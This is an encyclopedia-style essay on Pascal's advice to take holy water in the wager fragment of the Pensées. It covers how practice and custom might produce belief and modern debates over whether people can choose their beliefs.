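# Pascal's holy-water advice: acquiring a belief by practising it

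## Pascal's advice and the problem it answers

Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) was a French mathematician, physicist and religious writer. He designed a calculating machine, arranged for his brother-in-law to read a mercury barometer at the foot and the top of a mountain, and in 1654 exchanged letters with Pierre Fermat about calculating chances in gambling. One night that November he had an experience that he took to be a religious conversion. He sewed a written record of it into his coat and carried it until he died. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blaise Pascal*, he spent part of his last years collecting notes for a book defending the Catholic faith, but illness and an early death kept him from finishing it.

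Those notes are the *Pensées* ("thoughts"). His associates published them in 1670 with a preface promising that they had added and changed nothing, but *Éditer les Pensées* reports that they did much more than select. Pascal had sorted the notes into bundles with provisional titles but left no order for reading them, so later editors arranged and numbered them in their own ways. The passage recommending holy water is number 233 in Léon Brunschvicg's edition, 418 in Louis Lafuma's and 680 in Philippe Sellier's, as Albert Raffelt records in his German translation of Pascal's *Infini rien* ("infinite, nothing", after its opening words). The manuscript is two pieces of paper covered in corrections and afterthoughts, with handwriting running in all directions, and nobody can be sure that Pascal meant to print everything on them in his own voice.

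### The wager

The fragment is famous for an argument that philosophers call Pascal's wager. Pascal writes in the *Pensées* that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but that everyone has to bet, since living without God is already betting against him. So he compares the two bets as a gambler would. The expected value of a bet is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a ticket costs one dollar and pays three when a fair coin lands heads, the buyer ends up two dollars ahead half the time and one dollar behind the other half, so the ticket is worth buying for its average gain of fifty cents. Pascal reasons the same way with lives as the stakes, and finds that at even odds a person who has to play would be foolish not to risk one life to win three. Then he raises the prize to an eternity of happiness. Let p be the probability that a reader gives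 to God's existence, and f the finite result of betting on God if there is none. In the modern notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager*, the expected value of betting on God is ∞ × p + f × (1 − p), which is infinite for any p above zero, however small. On the usual reading, the bet against God has only finite outcomes, so its expected value is finite and betting on God is the better choice.

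The argument gives no evidence that God exists. Thirouin (1994) stresses in *Propositions sur le « Pari » de Pascal* that Pascal turns to the bet only after giving up on proof, and that the bet rests on a rule for acting, which he had developed to divide the stakes fairly when gamblers break off a game. The argument offers a reason to want to believe, but a reader could follow every step and be no more convinced that God exists than before. Pascal anticipated this objection and included it in the text.

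### The unbeliever's reply

Much of the fragment is a conversation between Pascal and an unnamed unbeliever. The man objects that the right course is not to bet at all, and Pascal replies that he is "embarked" and has no such option. The man then worries that he may be staking too much, which prompts the long calculation. After it, he grants the argument and asks only whether there is some way of seeing the faces of the cards. Pascal answers that there is, through Scripture and the rest.

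The man does not take up the offer. He says that his hands are tied and his mouth is closed, that he has to bet and is not free, and that he is "so made" that he cannot believe. He asks what Pascal would have him do.

Pascal agrees that the man cannot believe and tells him to learn at least where this inability comes from, rather than repeating the calculation or turning to the proofs from Scripture. If the man is unable to believe, Pascal says, "it is because of your passions". The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager* quotes this key clause from a modern translation. The clause is in Lafuma's edition of the French *Pensées*, but W. F. Trotter's 1910 English translation omits it. Pascal argues that since reason leads the man to belief and he still cannot believe, the obstacle must be something other than a lack of reasons. He therefore advises the man to stop looking for more proofs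 and work on weakening his passions, by which he seems to mean chiefly the man's attachment to pleasure, glory and luxury.

The man wants faith but does not know how to reach it, and he asks for a cure for his unbelief. Pascal tells him to learn from people who were once bound as he is and who now stake everything they have. They began by doing everything as if they believed. They took holy water, the blessed water with which Catholics cross themselves on entering a church, and had masses said, meaning that they asked a priest to celebrate mass for some purpose of theirs. Pascal promises that this will quite naturally make the man believe and will also "abêtir" him, a verb formed from the French for "beast", which Trotter softens to "deaden your acuteness".

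The man replies that this is just what he is afraid of. "And why?" Pascal asks. "What have you to lose?"

Pascal then explains in one line that the practice lessens the passions, and closes with what the man stands to gain. He will be faithful, honest, humble, grateful and generous. He will lose some poisonous pleasures but have other pleasures. At each step he will see more clearly how certain the gain is and how little he has risked, until he recognises that he has bet on something certain and given nothing for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if this is right, there is no gamble left, because the religious life is better whether or not God exists. The case then depends on whether a religious life would be better for this man even if there were no God, which Pascal asserts but does not argue for.

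Raffelt laid out his translation of Pascal to show the stages of revision in the manuscript, following an arrangement by Georges Brunet. In that layout, the lines about the passions look like an insertion. In what seems to be the earlier draft, the man complains that he is not free, and Pascal at once tells him to learn from others who were bound like him and who began with holy water and masses. Pascal therefore seems to have written this advice before he added the lines diagnosing the man's problem.

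Thirouin reads the conversation as one long retreat by the unbeliever, a series of "buts". He calls the last of them bad faith, since the man has lost the debate and simply dismisses the result. Thirouin is interested in Pascal's willingness to let him do this. Pascal held that the will has a large part in what people believe and that a demonstration can be compelling and still fail to persuade, so he drops his calculation without protest and builds the rest of the fragment on its failure to persuade.

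The charge of bad faith seems unfair, though. The man has admitted that believing would be a good bet, but this does not commit him to thinking that God exists. He could be free of vanity and greed and still find that a large prize for believing something does not make it seem any more likely to be true. Pascal's step from "you cannot believe" to "your passions prevent you" overlooks this possibility. He does have an answer of sorts: he has pointed the man to Scripture, and the man has not looked. Elsewhere in the *Pensées* he is scathing about people who spend a few hours with a book of the Bible, put some questions to a priest, and then boast that they have searched in vain.

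### Belief, credence, acceptance and reasons

A few terms from present-day philosophy help to state the man's trouble exactly. To believe something is to take it to be true, which need not involve reflection or doubt. To use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), people believe that there is a coffee mug on the desk without asking themselves whether it is there. Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025) lists the existence of God among its examples right after 2 + 2 = 4, and in this sense believing either one is the same type of attitude.

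Credence is a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open. On the standard account, she should be willing to pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is open and nothing otherwise. A person can have a high credence in a proposition without believing it. A woman with one ticket in a large lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still regard the matter as open, while she believes outright, with rather less confidence, that her son is at school. The difference also affects what people do. In an example Fogal develops in *Reasons and Belief*, a host who believes there is beer in the fridge offers one to a thirsty guest, while a host who merely thinks it more likely than not checks first.

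To accept a proposition is to treat it as true in what one does, whether or not one believes it. A scientist may build years of research on a theory that she does not think is literally true. People can also believe without accepting. A man may be sure that his ladder is steady and still refuse to rely on it until he has tested it, because a fall would be so bad. Philosophers generally regard acceptance as more a matter of choice than belief is. They disagree about doxastic voluntarism, the view that people can choose at least some of their beliefs.

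Reasons for belief also differ. An epistemic reason bears on whether a proposition is true, while a practical reason bears on whether it would be good to believe it. For example, a man is waiting for the result of a blood test that the laboratory has already run. His last five tests were clear, which is an epistemic reason to believe that this one is clear. He would sleep better tonight if he believed it, which is a practical reason but has no bearing on the result.

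Some philosophers deny that practical reasons can be reasons for belief. *The Game of Belief* (2019) argues against them, citing a range of examples in which people seem to have practical reasons to believe things. Fogal accepts that practical and evidential reasons for belief are both genuine, but thinks that they do not usually combine to settle what a person ought to believe. Pascal's advice may not depend on either view being right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* distinguishes having reason to think that a proposition is true from having reason to act so as to come to believe it. Taking holy water is an action, and everyone agrees that there can be practical reasons for actions.

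In these terms, the unbeliever does not believe that God exists but has some credence that he does, since with a credence of zero the wager would give him no reason to bet. He has a very strong practical reason to acquire the belief, but by Pascal's own account reason cannot decide the question for him. Pascal tells him to begin with acceptance, which he can choose, and to let belief follow. But a person could do everything on Pascal's list for years and remain an unbeliever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this difficulty along with a possible reply, that God would reward the sincere attempt. The reply saves the wager, but it means the man could win without ever believing.

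### Finding out, or making oneself believe

It is unclear from the fragment what kind of activity Pascal is recommending. On one reading, it is a form of inquiry. Pascal was willing to call people without faith reasonable if they were searching for God wholeheartedly. If the passions distort judgement, it makes sense to quiet them before judging, much as someone might stop drinking for a month before deciding whether to leave a marriage. On this reading, taking part in the life of the Church clears the unbeliever's head so that he can see what was already there.

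Other parts of the text fit this badly. Pascal tells the man to turn away from proofs, and he names the conclusion in advance. He also predicts that the man will feel more certain at every step, which we would expect whether the practice was uncovering a truth or only producing a conviction. Note 240, a few pages after the wager in *Selections from Pascal's Pensées*, makes the difficulty sharper. People tell Pascal that they would soon give up pleasure if they had faith. He answers that they would soon have faith if they gave up pleasure, and that they can test this. But they would only be testing whether giving up pleasure leads to faith, so a man could carry out the trial and come to believe without learning anything about God.

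Pascal's theology complicates both readings. He held that saving faith is a gift from God, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that on his own principles nobody can bring it about in himself by reasoning or by wagering. He may therefore have thought that taking holy water prepares a person for a faith that only God can give. If so, he did not suppose that people can produce true faith in themselves, but this gives the unbeliever no way to tell, once he believes, whether he has received a gift or acquired a habit.

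Pascal advises the unbeliever to act as believers do, in their company, until he believes. It is open to question whether this is a way of finding out or a way of making oneself believe. The same question now arises outside religion, for people who join courses, reading groups and fellowships on AI risk (the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction) in order to judge the matter from inside. Like Pascal's unbeliever, they learn from people many of whom are already convinced, though he has decided beforehand which answer he would like to reach and they may not have.

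## How Pascal thought practice leads to belief

Whether taking holy water is a way of finding out depends partly on how the practice affects the person who takes it up. Pascal never explained this in one place. In the wager fragment he says only that the practice weakens the passions. The rest has to come from short notes he wrote for other parts of his book. Brunschvicg grouped most of these notes under the heading "Of the Means of Belief". The notes do not agree on every point, and Pascal may never have meant them to form one theory.

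### Reason, custom and inspiration

In fragment 245 Pascal names three sources of belief: reason, custom and inspiration. Custom here means repeated practice and the habits it leaves behind, and inspiration means God's direct action on a person. Pascal thinks a Christian needs all three, and should open his mind to the proofs, confirm himself in them by custom, and offer himself humbly to inspiration, which alone has a "true and saving effect".

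Fragment 252 is mostly about custom. Pascal begins by observing that people can prove very little of what they believe. Nobody has demonstrated that there will be a tomorrow or that we shall die, yet people believe nothing more firmly. Pascal concludes that custom persuades them of both. He writes that custom also makes people Christians, Turks (by which he means Muslims), heathens, artisans and soldiers. He adds in brackets that Christians have one thing more than pagans, the faith they receive in baptism. Trotter's English mistranslates this as a remark about how many people believe in baptism, but Yamajo quotes the French correctly in *Une problématique dans le fragment « Infini rien »*.

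Pascal thought custom has this power because human beings are "as much automatic as intellectual". He used "the automaton" or "the machine" to mean the part of a person moved by habit rather than argument. He took the idea from René Descartes, who thought that animals were machines. According to a note in Trotter's translation, Pascal attributed whatever does not come from reflection to a mechanism rooted in the body that extends into the mind through imagination and the passions. Proofs convince only the mind, but custom bends the automaton, which pulls the mind along without the person noticing.

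In *Aposta e bestificação*, Oliva (2025) argues that bodily practice alone does not produce belief, citing the Pascal scholar Jean Laporte's remark that it is not the body that believes. Two of Pascal's other notes support this view. In fragment 536, a man who hears often enough that he is a fool ends up believing it, and silently repeating it to himself has the same effect. In fragment 308, subjects have so often seen the king surrounded by his retinue that his face alone comes to inspire the terror they felt at the whole display. Oliva concludes that taking holy water works through the impression it makes on the imagination, so moving the hand alone would do nothing. In *Pascal and the Therapy of Faith*, Robbins (2015) similarly argues that a person cannot think about whatever he likes during mass and expect the habit to form. Robbins also notes that Pascal, in his *Provincial Letters*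 against the Jesuits, warned that thoughtless ritual can give people a false sense of being saved.

Pascal thinks that even someone with good proofs needs custom. He says reason is slow because it has to keep many principles in view at once, and when it loses sight of one it falls asleep or wanders. Nobody can keep hold of a proof all day, so a person has to acquire "an easier belief", which habit maintains without effort. Lyraud (2021), in *Penser le corps*, compares this with Pascal's calculating machine. In a notice recommending the machine, Pascal explained that anyone who calculates with a pen has to keep carrying and borrowing numbers, which soon tires the mind and leads to mistakes. The machine's user needs only judgement, because the machine takes the place of his memory.

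Habit saves effort, as Pascal's calculating machine does, but it doesn't ensure accuracy. The machine gives the right total because Pascal built it to follow the rules of arithmetic, whereas a habit preserves whatever a person has practised, including mistakes.

### The steps from holy water to faith

Taken together, the notes describe roughly this process. The unbeliever repeats the acts of believers, which weakens his passions and so his resistance to the belief. Habit then makes the belief easy to hold, so that he no longer has to keep the arguments in mind. This is still only human belief. It becomes saving faith if God gives him grace, the help that God grants freely and nobody can earn.

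Pascal says least about how outward acts weaken the passions. He seems to have been thinking largely of pride. Lyraud quotes a note in which he says that outward penances prepare a person for inward ones, as humiliations prepare him for humility. A proud man who kneels every day gets used to a posture he would once have found degrading, and in time he may kneel sincerely. Oliva adds that a Christian routine makes the Christian life seem natural and therefore less hard to live. These explanations are plausible for pride and for fear of an unfamiliar way of life, but it is harder to see how holy water would cure a taste for luxury. In fragment 240, Pascal simply tells people to give up their pleasures.

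Pascal also thought that the passions stand in the way of belief. In fragment 187 he says that people despise religion, hate it and fear that it is true. Someone who fears a conclusion has a motive for avoiding the subject, and in fragment 259 Pascal says that ordinary people can avoid thinking about what they do not wish to think about. He gives the example of a Jewish father who tells his son not to meditate on the passages about the Messiah. He adds that false religions survive in this way, and that for many people the true one does too. So the passions can prevent belief by keeping the unbeliever from looking at the arguments for God, even if they give him no argument against God.

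Pascal's plan in fragment 187 is to show that religion is not contrary to reason, then to make good people wish that it were true, and finally to show that it is true. Oliva connects the holy water with this plan, arguing that the practice helps people's wish that religion be true overcome their fear that it is. But someone who wishes something to be true also has a motive to look at only one side of the question. Pascal treats the fear as a distortion and the wish as a help, and he does not explain why the wish would distort judgement any less.

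The claims about acts, passions and habits are psychological. A person of any religion or none could accept or reject them on the evidence, and psychologists have since run experiments on whether practice changes belief. Pascal's diagnosis of this man is partly psychological and partly theological. Yamajo points out that passions explain people's distance from God only to the converted, since the explanation rests on the doctrine that human nature has been corrupt since the Fall. The unbeliever in the fragment never agrees that his passions are the trouble.

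The claim about grace is purely theological. In fragment 248, Pascal contrasts faith, which is God's gift, with proof, which is human. He writes in fragment 282 that reasoning can give religion to people who lack this gift, but that until God gives them spiritual insight their faith is "only human, and useless for salvation". Robbins therefore holds that Pascal offered habit as a way to remove obstacles to human faith, never as a means of obtaining divine faith. Pascal's theology separated the two kinds of faith especially sharply. He was close to the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement that followed Augustine's late writings and held that sinners can contribute nothing to their own salvation and that God can withdraw his grace at any instant.

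Outward acts also have a religious purpose that does not depend on their effect on habits. In fragment 250 Pascal says that to obtain anything from God, a person has to kneel and pray with his lips as well as inwardly. The proud man who would not submit to God thereby submits to something merely physical. In fragment 249 Pascal says that it is superstition to put one's hope in formalities and pride to refuse them. By this standard, an unbeliever who took holy water and simply waited for faith to arrive would be superstitious. Pascal grants in fragment 251 that learned people might prefer a purely intellectual religion, but he thinks outward forms do them good by humbling them.

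Beginners and believers perform the same acts, so outward behaviour does not show when someone has converted. Yamajo observes that Pascal's own behaviour illustrates this, because he closes the wager by saying that its author knelt in prayer both before and after it. Looking inward does not help much either, because, as Pascal writes in fragment 275, people often mistake their imagination for their heart and believe they are converted as soon as they think of being converted.

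### "Cela vous fera croire et vous abêtira"

The sentence that promises belief reads in French, "Naturellement même cela vous fera croire et vous abêtira". The verb *abêtir* comes from *bête*, which means both "beast" and "stupid", and translators have had trouble with it. Trotter's "deaden your acuteness" makes it sound like a slight loss of sharpness. Jonathan Bennett has "will make you stupid", but wonders in a note whether Pascal could really have meant it. He also quotes Roger Ariew's translation, "This will make you believe naturally and mechanically", which he finds less jarring.

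The friends who published the *Pensées* in 1670 avoided the problem of the verb *abêtira* ("will make you stupid") by omitting its sentence, along with the holy water and the masses. Their version advises the reader to imitate the outward actions of believers if he cannot yet share their inward dispositions. The verb did not appear in a printed edition of the *Pensées* until the nineteenth century.

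According to Oliva, the historian of philosophy Étienne Gilson argued in 1932 that readers should take the verb literally. Gilson thought Pascal was recommending the behaviour of animals as a model. Pascal's friends at Port-Royal, the convent at the centre of the Jansenist movement, accepted Descartes's view that animals are machines, so becoming like a beast would mean letting the machine in oneself run. Ariew's translation follows this reading. Oliva thinks the reading is incomplete, because Pascal was more interested in animals' instinct than in their machinery. In the preface to a treatise on the vacuum, Pascal wrote that instinct makes animals repeat the same behaviour indefinitely. The unbeliever would become like them by repeating the acts of a Christian without stopping to ask why.

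Yamajo gives Pascal's verb *abêtir* a milder sense. The man suspends his judgement for a while, takes up the practices, and finds once he believes that the choice was a good one. Oliva goes furthest, defining the state as turning everything in one's power towards the infinite before believing in it or understanding it. He even counts Pascal's reasoning in the wager as an example. But the unbeliever is frightened as soon as he hears the word, and it is difficult to see why anyone would fear the state Oliva describes.

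He has evidently heard the ordinary meaning, and Pascal does not correct him. Pascal probably wanted both senses. The sense of animal or machine would explain how the practice works, and with the insult Pascal would be warning a clever man that it will hurt his pride. The insult also fits the earlier part of the fragment, where Pascal says that Christians themselves call their religion a foolishness.

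Pascal would deny that the man has to give up his reason. In fragment 270 he writes, following Augustine, that reason would never submit if it did not judge that it sometimes ought to, and in fragment 272 he adds that nothing conforms so well to reason as this disavowal of reason. On this view the man uses his own reason to decide to take the holy water, but he does so only once, at the beginning. If the practice makes him less inclined to examine things, he will find it harder to notice later if the decision was a mistake. This is a sensible fear, and Pascal's question "What have you to lose?" does not answer it.

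### Instilling a belief or removing an obstacle

Some of these notes suggest that practice instils a belief, and would do so whether the belief were true or false. Others suggest that it removes an obstacle, the passions, so that a person can see reasons that were there all along. If practice instils a belief, what a man comes to believe depends on which practice he takes up. If it only removes an obstacle, the result depends on what reasons there are. A man who lost his passions in some other way, perhaps through a long illness, would then be as likely to believe as one who practised, and he would remain an unbeliever if the reasons were poor.

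Pascal's plans for his book favour the obstacle-removing reading. In fragment 246, he plans a letter urging people to seek God, followed by one "On removing obstacles", which he identifies with the discourse on the machine. Yamajo reports that the editor Philippe Sellier thinks the wager fragment is this discourse. If Sellier is right, Pascal himself filed the advice about holy water under the removal of obstacles. Pascal also mentions "seeking by reason" in the same note. In fragment 247, he imagines a friend who prefers not to seek because, by Christianity's own account, believing in it would be no use to him. Pascal's planned answer is "The machine". Since he is replying to a refusal to search, he seems to regard practice as part of the search.

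Robbins compares such practice to the work of a psychoanalyst who overcomes a patient's emotional resistance and so persuades him that he is not surrounded by enemies. The patient does not reach this belief through argument alone, but that does not make it a worse belief. However, the psychoanalyst can check that there are no enemies, so the patient's fear is clearly an obstacle to the truth. Pascal says in the wager that reason cannot settle whether God exists, so it is not clear that he is entitled to treat the man's unbelief in the same way.

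Fragment 252 strongly supports the instilling reading. If custom makes some people Christians and others Turks, what people believe depends on what they practise, which invites the objection that Pascal's method would work for any creed. In another note that supports this reading, Pascal writes that a person who accustoms himself to the faith believes it, and "can no longer help fearing hell, and believes nothing else". Lyraud stresses that on a literal reading this person believes the faith but does not yet believe in God; he has got used to how believers live and what it commits them to. That he "believes nothing else" does not sound like the result of clearing his sight.

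Custom has two roles in fragment 252. It makes people Christians, Turks or heathens, usually before they have examined anything, and it preserves beliefs whose truth a person has already seen. Pascal recommends turning to custom "when once the mind has seen where the truth is", because otherwise the belief slips away at every hour. He says the mind needs to see the reasons only once in a lifetime, while the automaton needs constant practice. Preserving a belief this way is not suspicious, since a mathematician does the same when she relies for years on a theorem whose proof she worked through once.

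Lyraud points out that the unbeliever, unlike her, has not yet seen the truth that habit would hold in place, so he would be steeping himself in another person's belief. Lyraud grants that the man's reason inclines him to believe and that his passions prevent him from following it, but his reason has shown him only that God is a good bet. Custom would have to produce his belief, as it does the Turk's.

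Pascal seems not to have settled whether practice should come before or after the proofs of Christianity. Robbins finds hints in the notes that it could come first, since Christianity itself holds that reasoning is useless for salvation, and other hints that it should come afterwards, to strengthen the proofs. The order matters a great deal, because someone who starts practising after he has examined the proofs and found them good is protecting a conclusion he has already reached, while someone who practises first will examine the proofs, if he ever does, as a believer.

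In fragment 260, Pascal says that one should believe nothing without putting oneself in the position of never having heard it, and that only the constant voice of a person's own reason should make him believe. A person can follow this rule first and then let custom take over, but a man who has spent years acting as a believer can hardly put himself back in the position of never having heard of Christianity.

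In fragment 240, Pascal invites people to give up pleasure and see whether faith soon follows. They claim that faith would make them give up pleasure, but he says he cannot test this because he cannot give them faith, which is a fair argument for beginning with pleasure. His proposal is closer to an experiment than the advice in the wager, and cleaner, because it involves no holy water or masses. If a man gave up his pleasures, took up no religious practice and came to believe, this would be some evidence that his pleasures had been in the way. The unbeliever in the wager weakens his passions and also rehearses Christianity every day, so when he comes to believe, nobody can say which of the two produced the belief.

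The test still has serious faults. Pascal says "soon" without saying when, and he does not say how much pleasure a person has to give up. If no faith came, he could always reply that the man had not really renounced anything, or that God had withheld faith, as his theology says God may do to anyone. And a man who gives up his pleasures to find out whether faith will follow will probably think about religion the whole time, so the experiment is less separate from religious practice than it looks.

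Pascal's notes seem to fit a mixed account better than either reading alone. Giving up pleasures may remove an obstacle to belief, but it doesn't give a man any particular belief, so Pascal needs custom to supply one. The obstacle-removing reading explains why he wants the passions weakened, but fasting would have done that just as well. The instilling reading explains why he asks for holy water and masses instead.

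Pascal noticed a related difficulty in choosing whom to learn from. In fragment 6 he writes that conversation forms people's minds and feelings and can also spoil them, so it is important to choose one's company well. But nobody can choose well unless good company has already formed his judgement. Pascal calls this a circle and says that those who get out of it are fortunate. The unbeliever faces the same circle, because he has to decide whether believers are good teachers before their company has had any effect on his judgement.

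## How much control people have over their beliefs

Pascal's unbeliever says that he cannot believe, and Pascal accepts this. Both assume that a man cannot start believing in God just by deciding to, though Pascal thinks he can do things that will lead him to believe in time. Most philosophers today would agree that he cannot simply decide, but they disagree about whether there are exceptions and whether an indirect method like Pascal's gives people control over their beliefs or something weaker.

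### Alston's four kinds of control

The philosopher William Alston distinguished four kinds of control in a 1988 article, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) largely follows him. One of these is basic control, which people have over anything they can do simply by deciding to, such as raising an arm. If people had basic control over their beliefs, they could start to believe that it will rain tomorrow as easily as they raise an arm, without looking at a forecast. Philosophers now usually call this direct control, and many of them have it in mind when they argue about doxastic voluntarism.

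People have non-basic immediate control over things they can bring about straight away by doing something else, if nothing prevents it. A man can open a door by pushing it, unless it is stuck. A man holding a book can acquire a belief about the first word on page 3 by turning to the page, but he cannot choose which word he finds there. Sometimes people can choose which belief they acquire. Richard Feldman points out that anyone who wants to believe that his office lights are off can go to the office and turn them off. This works only for beliefs about things the believer can change, and no one can change whether God exists.

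Long-range control works through a series of actions over weeks or years, with other activities in between. Someone can lower his blood pressure this way, and he may be able to bring himself to share a political party's opinions by reading its newspapers and spending his evenings with its members. Indirect influence is weaker. A person who takes up healthier habits may lower his blood pressure without aiming to, and one who trains himself to be more critical of gossip will probably change his beliefs about his neighbours without having set out to believe anything in particular about them.

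Philosophers differ on whether Pascal's advice offers long-range control over belief or only influence. Jackson (2021), in *A Permissivist Defense of Pascal's Wager*, counts going to church in order to become a believer as long-range control, because the churchgoer aims at a particular belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston seems willing to call such an attempt influence if it is unlikely to succeed. The usual example of such an attempt is a person who takes holy water on Pascal's advice and may still not come to believe.

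Harvard's *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), a course handout, explains why Alston thought people lack control over their beliefs. People who control something usually succeed when they try to bring it about. Alston thought that people who try to give themselves a particular belief very rarely succeed, even if they select their evidence, seek out believers, avoid unbelievers and resort to hypnosis. Pascal, by contrast, promises that people who practise a belief will acquire it. Reflection can't settle the disagreement, because that would require counting the people who tried and failed as well as those who now believe.

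Whether someone is inquiring or persuading himself seems to depend more on his aim than on how often the practice produces belief. Two people might attend the same church for a year and come to hold the same belief, though one went to acquire it and the other went out of curiosity. The curious one was not trying to control his beliefs, but the company may have influenced him just as strongly.

### The offer of $500 million

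To argue that nobody has basic control over belief, Alston asks his readers to try to start believing, right now, that the United States is still a British colony. In case they have no motive, he asks them to imagine being offered $500 million to believe it and caring much more about the money than about the truth. He thinks he could not do it and doubts that anyone could. Pascal's wager looks like the same offer with a bigger prize, and several critics have rejected the wager for this reason. Jackson quotes one who says that an ideal reader of Pascal will no more come to believe in God than she would come to believe the earth is flat if someone paid her to.

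Alston's broader aim was to reject the idea that being justified in a belief means fulfilling a duty, or staying within one's rights, in holding it. He thought people can have duties only where they have enough control to carry them out. If people cannot choose their beliefs, he concluded, it makes little sense to speak of a duty to hold one.

Sharon Ryan objects that being unable to bring oneself to do something does not show a lack of control. She imagines driving past a mother and child. She could not bring herself to run them over, even for a million dollars, yet she freely drives on. But in this example Ryan has no wish to hit anyone, whereas Alston's reader wants the belief and would try hard to get it. If Ryan had wanted to turn the wheel and her arms had not moved, she would have lost control of the car.

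A better objection is that Alston's example is obviously false, while most people who wonder about God are not considering something obviously false to them. Alston answers that when a question is open and someone seems to choose a belief, she has really either come to see more reason on one side or accepted the proposition without believing it. He grants that she can decide to look for more evidence, but says this gives her control only over whether she forms an opinion, since she cannot decide what the evidence will show. Salmieri and Bayer (2013), in *How We Choose Our Beliefs*, reply that choosing a belief need not mean choosing to assent to one specific proposition. That may be right about a juror who decides to go through the evidence carefully, but Pascal's unbeliever wants one specific belief.

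Alston relies on his readers' sense of what they can do, but earlier philosophers reached different conclusions by introspection. Robert Holcot, a fourteenth-century Dominican, wrote that everyone knows from experience that he cannot command his will to assent to one side of an open question. Descartes thought it equally plain from experience that people are free to withhold assent from anything that is not completely certain. These views may be compatible, because Holcot is discussing adopting a belief and Descartes is mostly discussing withholding one. Brian Weatherson gives an everyday example of failing to withhold belief. Mark sees a carton in the fridge and concludes that there is orange juice. He lives in a student house, where people put empty cartons back, and he later blames himself for not stopping to think of this.

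### Whether belief at will is impossible in principle

Alston thought that people's inability to believe at will is a contingent fact about them, like their inability to control their gastric juices. Other philosophers think the nature of belief makes believing at will impossible for any creature. Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument for this in 1973, starting from the idea that beliefs aim at truth. If a man could acquire beliefs at will, he could acquire them whether or not they were true. But he could not be fully aware that he had acquired a belief merely by willing it and still regard it as something he takes to be true. So he would have to think that he had not willed any of the beliefs he had in fact willed. Williams asks how he could then know that he had this ability.

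In *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, Jonathan Bennett, who also translated Pascal's *abêtira* as "will make you stupid", describes an imaginary community called Credam. Its people can occasionally will themselves to believe something that it would be good to believe, but only if they already had some evidence for it, though they had found the evidence against it stronger. Paid volunteers have tried to acquire beliefs deeply at odds with everything else they think, and have always failed. As soon as a Credamite succeeds, he forgets how he came by the belief. If a friend tells him, he either refuses to believe the friend or accepts the story, in which case he usually loses the belief and then remembers having willed it. So every Credamite knows that he sometimes believes at will, though he never remembers willing a belief he still holds.

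The story shows a gap in Williams's argument. The Harvard handout gives a more familiar parallel: everyone knows that they forget things, although nobody can notice that they have forgotten a particular thing while they still don't remember it. A defender of Williams might reply that forgetting happens to people, whereas believing at will would be an action, and that people know what they can do by knowing what they are doing. But if several honest friends tell a Credamite what he did last week, he seems to learn something about his abilities.

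Bennett also objects that Williams's argument rules out too much. Williams says nobody could knowingly hold a belief he had willed, but his reason applies equally to a belief a man had paid a hypnotist to give him, and Williams accepts that hypnotists can do this. An explanation of why belief at will is impossible would have to identify what is special about willing a belief directly. Bennett also thinks belief at will is impossible, and calls the idea "chokingly unswallowable", but after trying several explanations he admits he cannot say why.

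Bennett's difficulty is that the line between believing at will and causing oneself to believe is thin. He imagines someone who can convince himself that tomorrow will be fine by thinking of fine weather and snapping his fingers in a certain way. Nobody can do this, but Bennett sees nothing incoherent in it, since the man does one thing to bring about another. A pill that produced beliefs would be no more puzzling. Pascal's advice works the same way, only more slowly, and Bennett sets it aside at the start as an uninteresting way of getting someone to believe. He thinks desires are similar. His character Lucrezia does not care about other people but notices that those who do are more serene and have better friendships. She cannot start caring on the spot, but she can set about becoming a person who cares, and if she succeeds, her concern will be real even though she acquired it for her own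 benefit.

Rettler (2018), in *Faith, Belief, and Control*, summarises an argument by Pamela Hieronymi that does not depend on what believers remember. Hieronymi argues that to believe something is to be committed to its truth, and so to be answerable to certain questions and criticisms. If a man believes that a glass filter pot makes better coffee than a machine, people can ask him why and criticise him if his reasons are bad. In believing it, he has answered the question of whether the pot makes better coffee. Now suppose someone offers him money to believe it. The money bears on whether the belief would be good to have, but not on which coffee is better. If he tried to believe for the money, he would be answering the question for a reason that he himself did not think relevant to it, and Hieronymi holds that nobody can do this.

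Hieronymi's argument seems the most convincing of these. It explains why Alston's offer fails, and why a larger sum would not help. Pascal's advice avoids the difficulty because the prize does bear on whether to take holy water. Her argument rules out believing something directly for a practical reason, but it leaves open whether people have some choice when the reasons that bear on its truth don't settle the matter.

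### Choosing when the evidence is balanced

Voluntarists have concentrated on cases where the evidence leaves room for doubt. Carl Ginet describes people who decide to believe something: a juror that a defendant is guilty, a poker player that her opponent is bluffing, and a driver fifty miles from home that she locked the front door. Blake Roeber describes a walk across a meadow during which you see a brownish object in a distant tree. Your daughter says it is a bird and your son says it is a plastic bag. At first you ought to have no opinion. As you get closer the evidence improves, until the object flies away and you have to believe that it was a bird. Roeber argues that somewhere in between, the evidence supported believing and suspending judgement equally well, and that you could then do either at will.

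Alston would say that the walker in Roeber's case either found the evidence good enough at some point or merely started to act as if the object were a bird. The second suggestion is hard to rule out. The walker can come to believe that the object is a bird while his credence stays at, say, 0.9, so he may be choosing only to stop treating the question as open. Bennett, by contrast, uses "believe" to mean regarding something as highly likely, and asks whether people can raise the probability they assign to something at will. Roeber's case does not show that they can.

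Jackson uses these cases to defend the wager. She assumes epistemic permissivism, the view that the same evidence can rationally permit more than one attitude to a proposition, and argues that if this is true of any proposition, it is true of the existence of God. The arguments on both sides have gone on for centuries, and there seem to be reasonable people on each side. In one survey, about 70% of professional philosophers were atheists, while about 70% of philosophers of religion were theists. If the evidence permits a person both to believe and to suspend judgement, she can often choose between them, either directly or by deliberating and concentrating on part of her evidence, which Jackson calls semi-direct control. And if either attitude is rational, she does nothing irrational by letting the prospect of reward decide between them.

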